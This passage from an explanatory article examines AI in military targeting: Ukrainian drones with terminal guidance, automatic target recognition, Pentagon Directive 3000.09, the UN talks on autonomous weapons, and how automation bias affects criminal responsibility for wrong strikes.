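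Dorsey and a former OpenAI staff member argue in *Testing the Limits* (2026) that such statements set a low bar, because drawing a line at weapons with no human involvement diverts attention from the decision-support systems that AI companies are helping to build now. The Minab strike supports their argument, since by every published account people approved the strike.

### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack

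The war in Ukraine has produced a narrower kind of delegation, called terminal guidance. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching its camera feed over a radio link, which jamming or a hill often cuts in the last few hundred metres. While the link still works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone towards it, even if the pilot loses contact.

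Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of such attacks from 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. The success rate measures whether the drone hits the target the pilot chose. If pilots launch 100 drones and misidentify the target in 5 cases, a success rate of 15 per cent means that about 14 drones hit a correct target and, on average, fewer than one hits a wrong one. At 75 per cent, about 71 hit a correct target and about 4 hit a wrong one. The share of hits that are wrong stays at 5 per cent because the software does not improve the pilot's choice of target.

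The pilot loses the chance to change his mind. A Reaper's crew can steer a missile away after launch if a child appears. But once a small drone has lost its link, nobody can call off the attack if the soldiers beside the vehicle raise their hands, or if the software confuses the vehicle with a similar one that drives across the picture. The time without control is short, since a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 25 seconds. Some units avoid losing the link by flying drones on a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect.

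Kahn treats such weapons as part of a long development. A Second World War bombsight helped the bombardier calculate when to release the bombs. Laser-guided bombs followed a laser spot that someone kept on the target, and satellite-guided bombs needed only coordinates. With automatic target recognition, an operator defines a type of target and an area called a "kill box", and the weapon searches that area for a match, so the operator no longer chooses the specific object it hits. If the search lasts half an hour instead of 25 seconds, an ambulance has far more time to drive into the area.

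Near the front line in Ukraine most civilians have fled, so a high share of the vehicles in view may be military. The same software could be wrong far more often in a town. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently are already in use in some conflicts. A Ukrainian drone developer told Military Times that the Minab strike had exposed a danger familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

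### Rules in force and under negotiation

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A drone that only finishes an attack on a vehicle its pilot has selected counts as semi-autonomous. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

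The Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate" human judgment could mean that a person must approve each target, or only that a commander must decide where and when to release a weapon that finds its own targets. Kahn defends the wording because it covers many kinds of system and leaves people responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The wording also lets the Pentagon decide how much judgment is enough.

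In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Under the declaration, states should test military AI and autonomous systems, keep senior officials involved in the most consequential uses, and train personnel to understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

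Talks on binding rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on one. When the conference ended on 21 November, members had agreed only to "elaborate" a possible instrument over two more years.

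*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee, where no single state can veto a resolution.

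The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricts the rest. This fits the evidence on recognition fairly well, since software is much more likely to identify a radar or a tank than to identify a fighter among civilians. But a treaty limited to weapons that select their own targets would not apply to a system like Maven or Lavender, where a person accepts the software's suggestion, however briefly they look at it.

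### Who answers for a wrong target?

Critics of autonomous weapons warn that nobody will be answerable when software attacks civilians. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, considers a problem that arises even when a person is involved. War crimes require a guilty state of mind. An operator who sees that the machine has targeted civilians and lets the attack go ahead has acted intentionally, and a court could convict him. But if he sincerely trusts the machine and fails to notice its error, he may lack the required state of mind.

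Coco asks what would have happened if the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, had shot down a civilian aircraft in 2003. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, and a crew convinced it was firing at a missile would not have intended that. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, was also enough for the crime, but negligence was not.

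A conviction could therefore depend on the form the bias takes. In the invented example of the farmers' pickup, the commander approved the strike although an analyst had told him that the supposed rockets were bending. A prosecutor could argue that he knew the risk and ignored it. An officer who never opened the video would be easier to accuse of carelessness, which may not be enough for a war crime. If an army taught its staff to trust the software completely, wrong attacks would be more likely and convictions would be harder to obtain.

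Giving a person only a veto may make automation bias worse. Coco reports research showing that the less people have to do in an automated process, the more they tend to trust the machine. Someone who can only stop a system as it selects and attacks targets is probably less likely to notice an error than someone who has to approve each attack.

When software makes the whole decision, no operator can be blamed, but a commander still chose the weapon, the place and the time. Kahn expects armed forces to write rules for assigning responsibility after accidents, as they do when ships run aground. Woodcock and Dorsey are less hopeful. They argue in Opinio Juris that software makes it harder to trace what information was available and who ignored it. They also fear that as fast, automated targeting becomes normal, courts and armies will begin to accept as reasonable some mistakes that they would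 once have condemned.

Human decisions haven't guaranteed accountability either. People made every decision in the Kabul strike, and nobody was punished for the ten deaths. Under international law, a state is responsible for failing to take feasible precautions, whatever its officers believed, but it may refuse to admit fault or pay compensation.

Coco recommends legislative, organisational and technical measures against over-reliance. A legislature could, for instance, make it an offence to approve an attack recklessly or to order reviews so short that nobody can check a target. Prosecutors would then need to know what the software proposed, what evidence was on the screen and how long the reviewer looked at it. The software can record this automatically, but prosecutors could use the records only if the army keeps them and lets an outside investigator see them.
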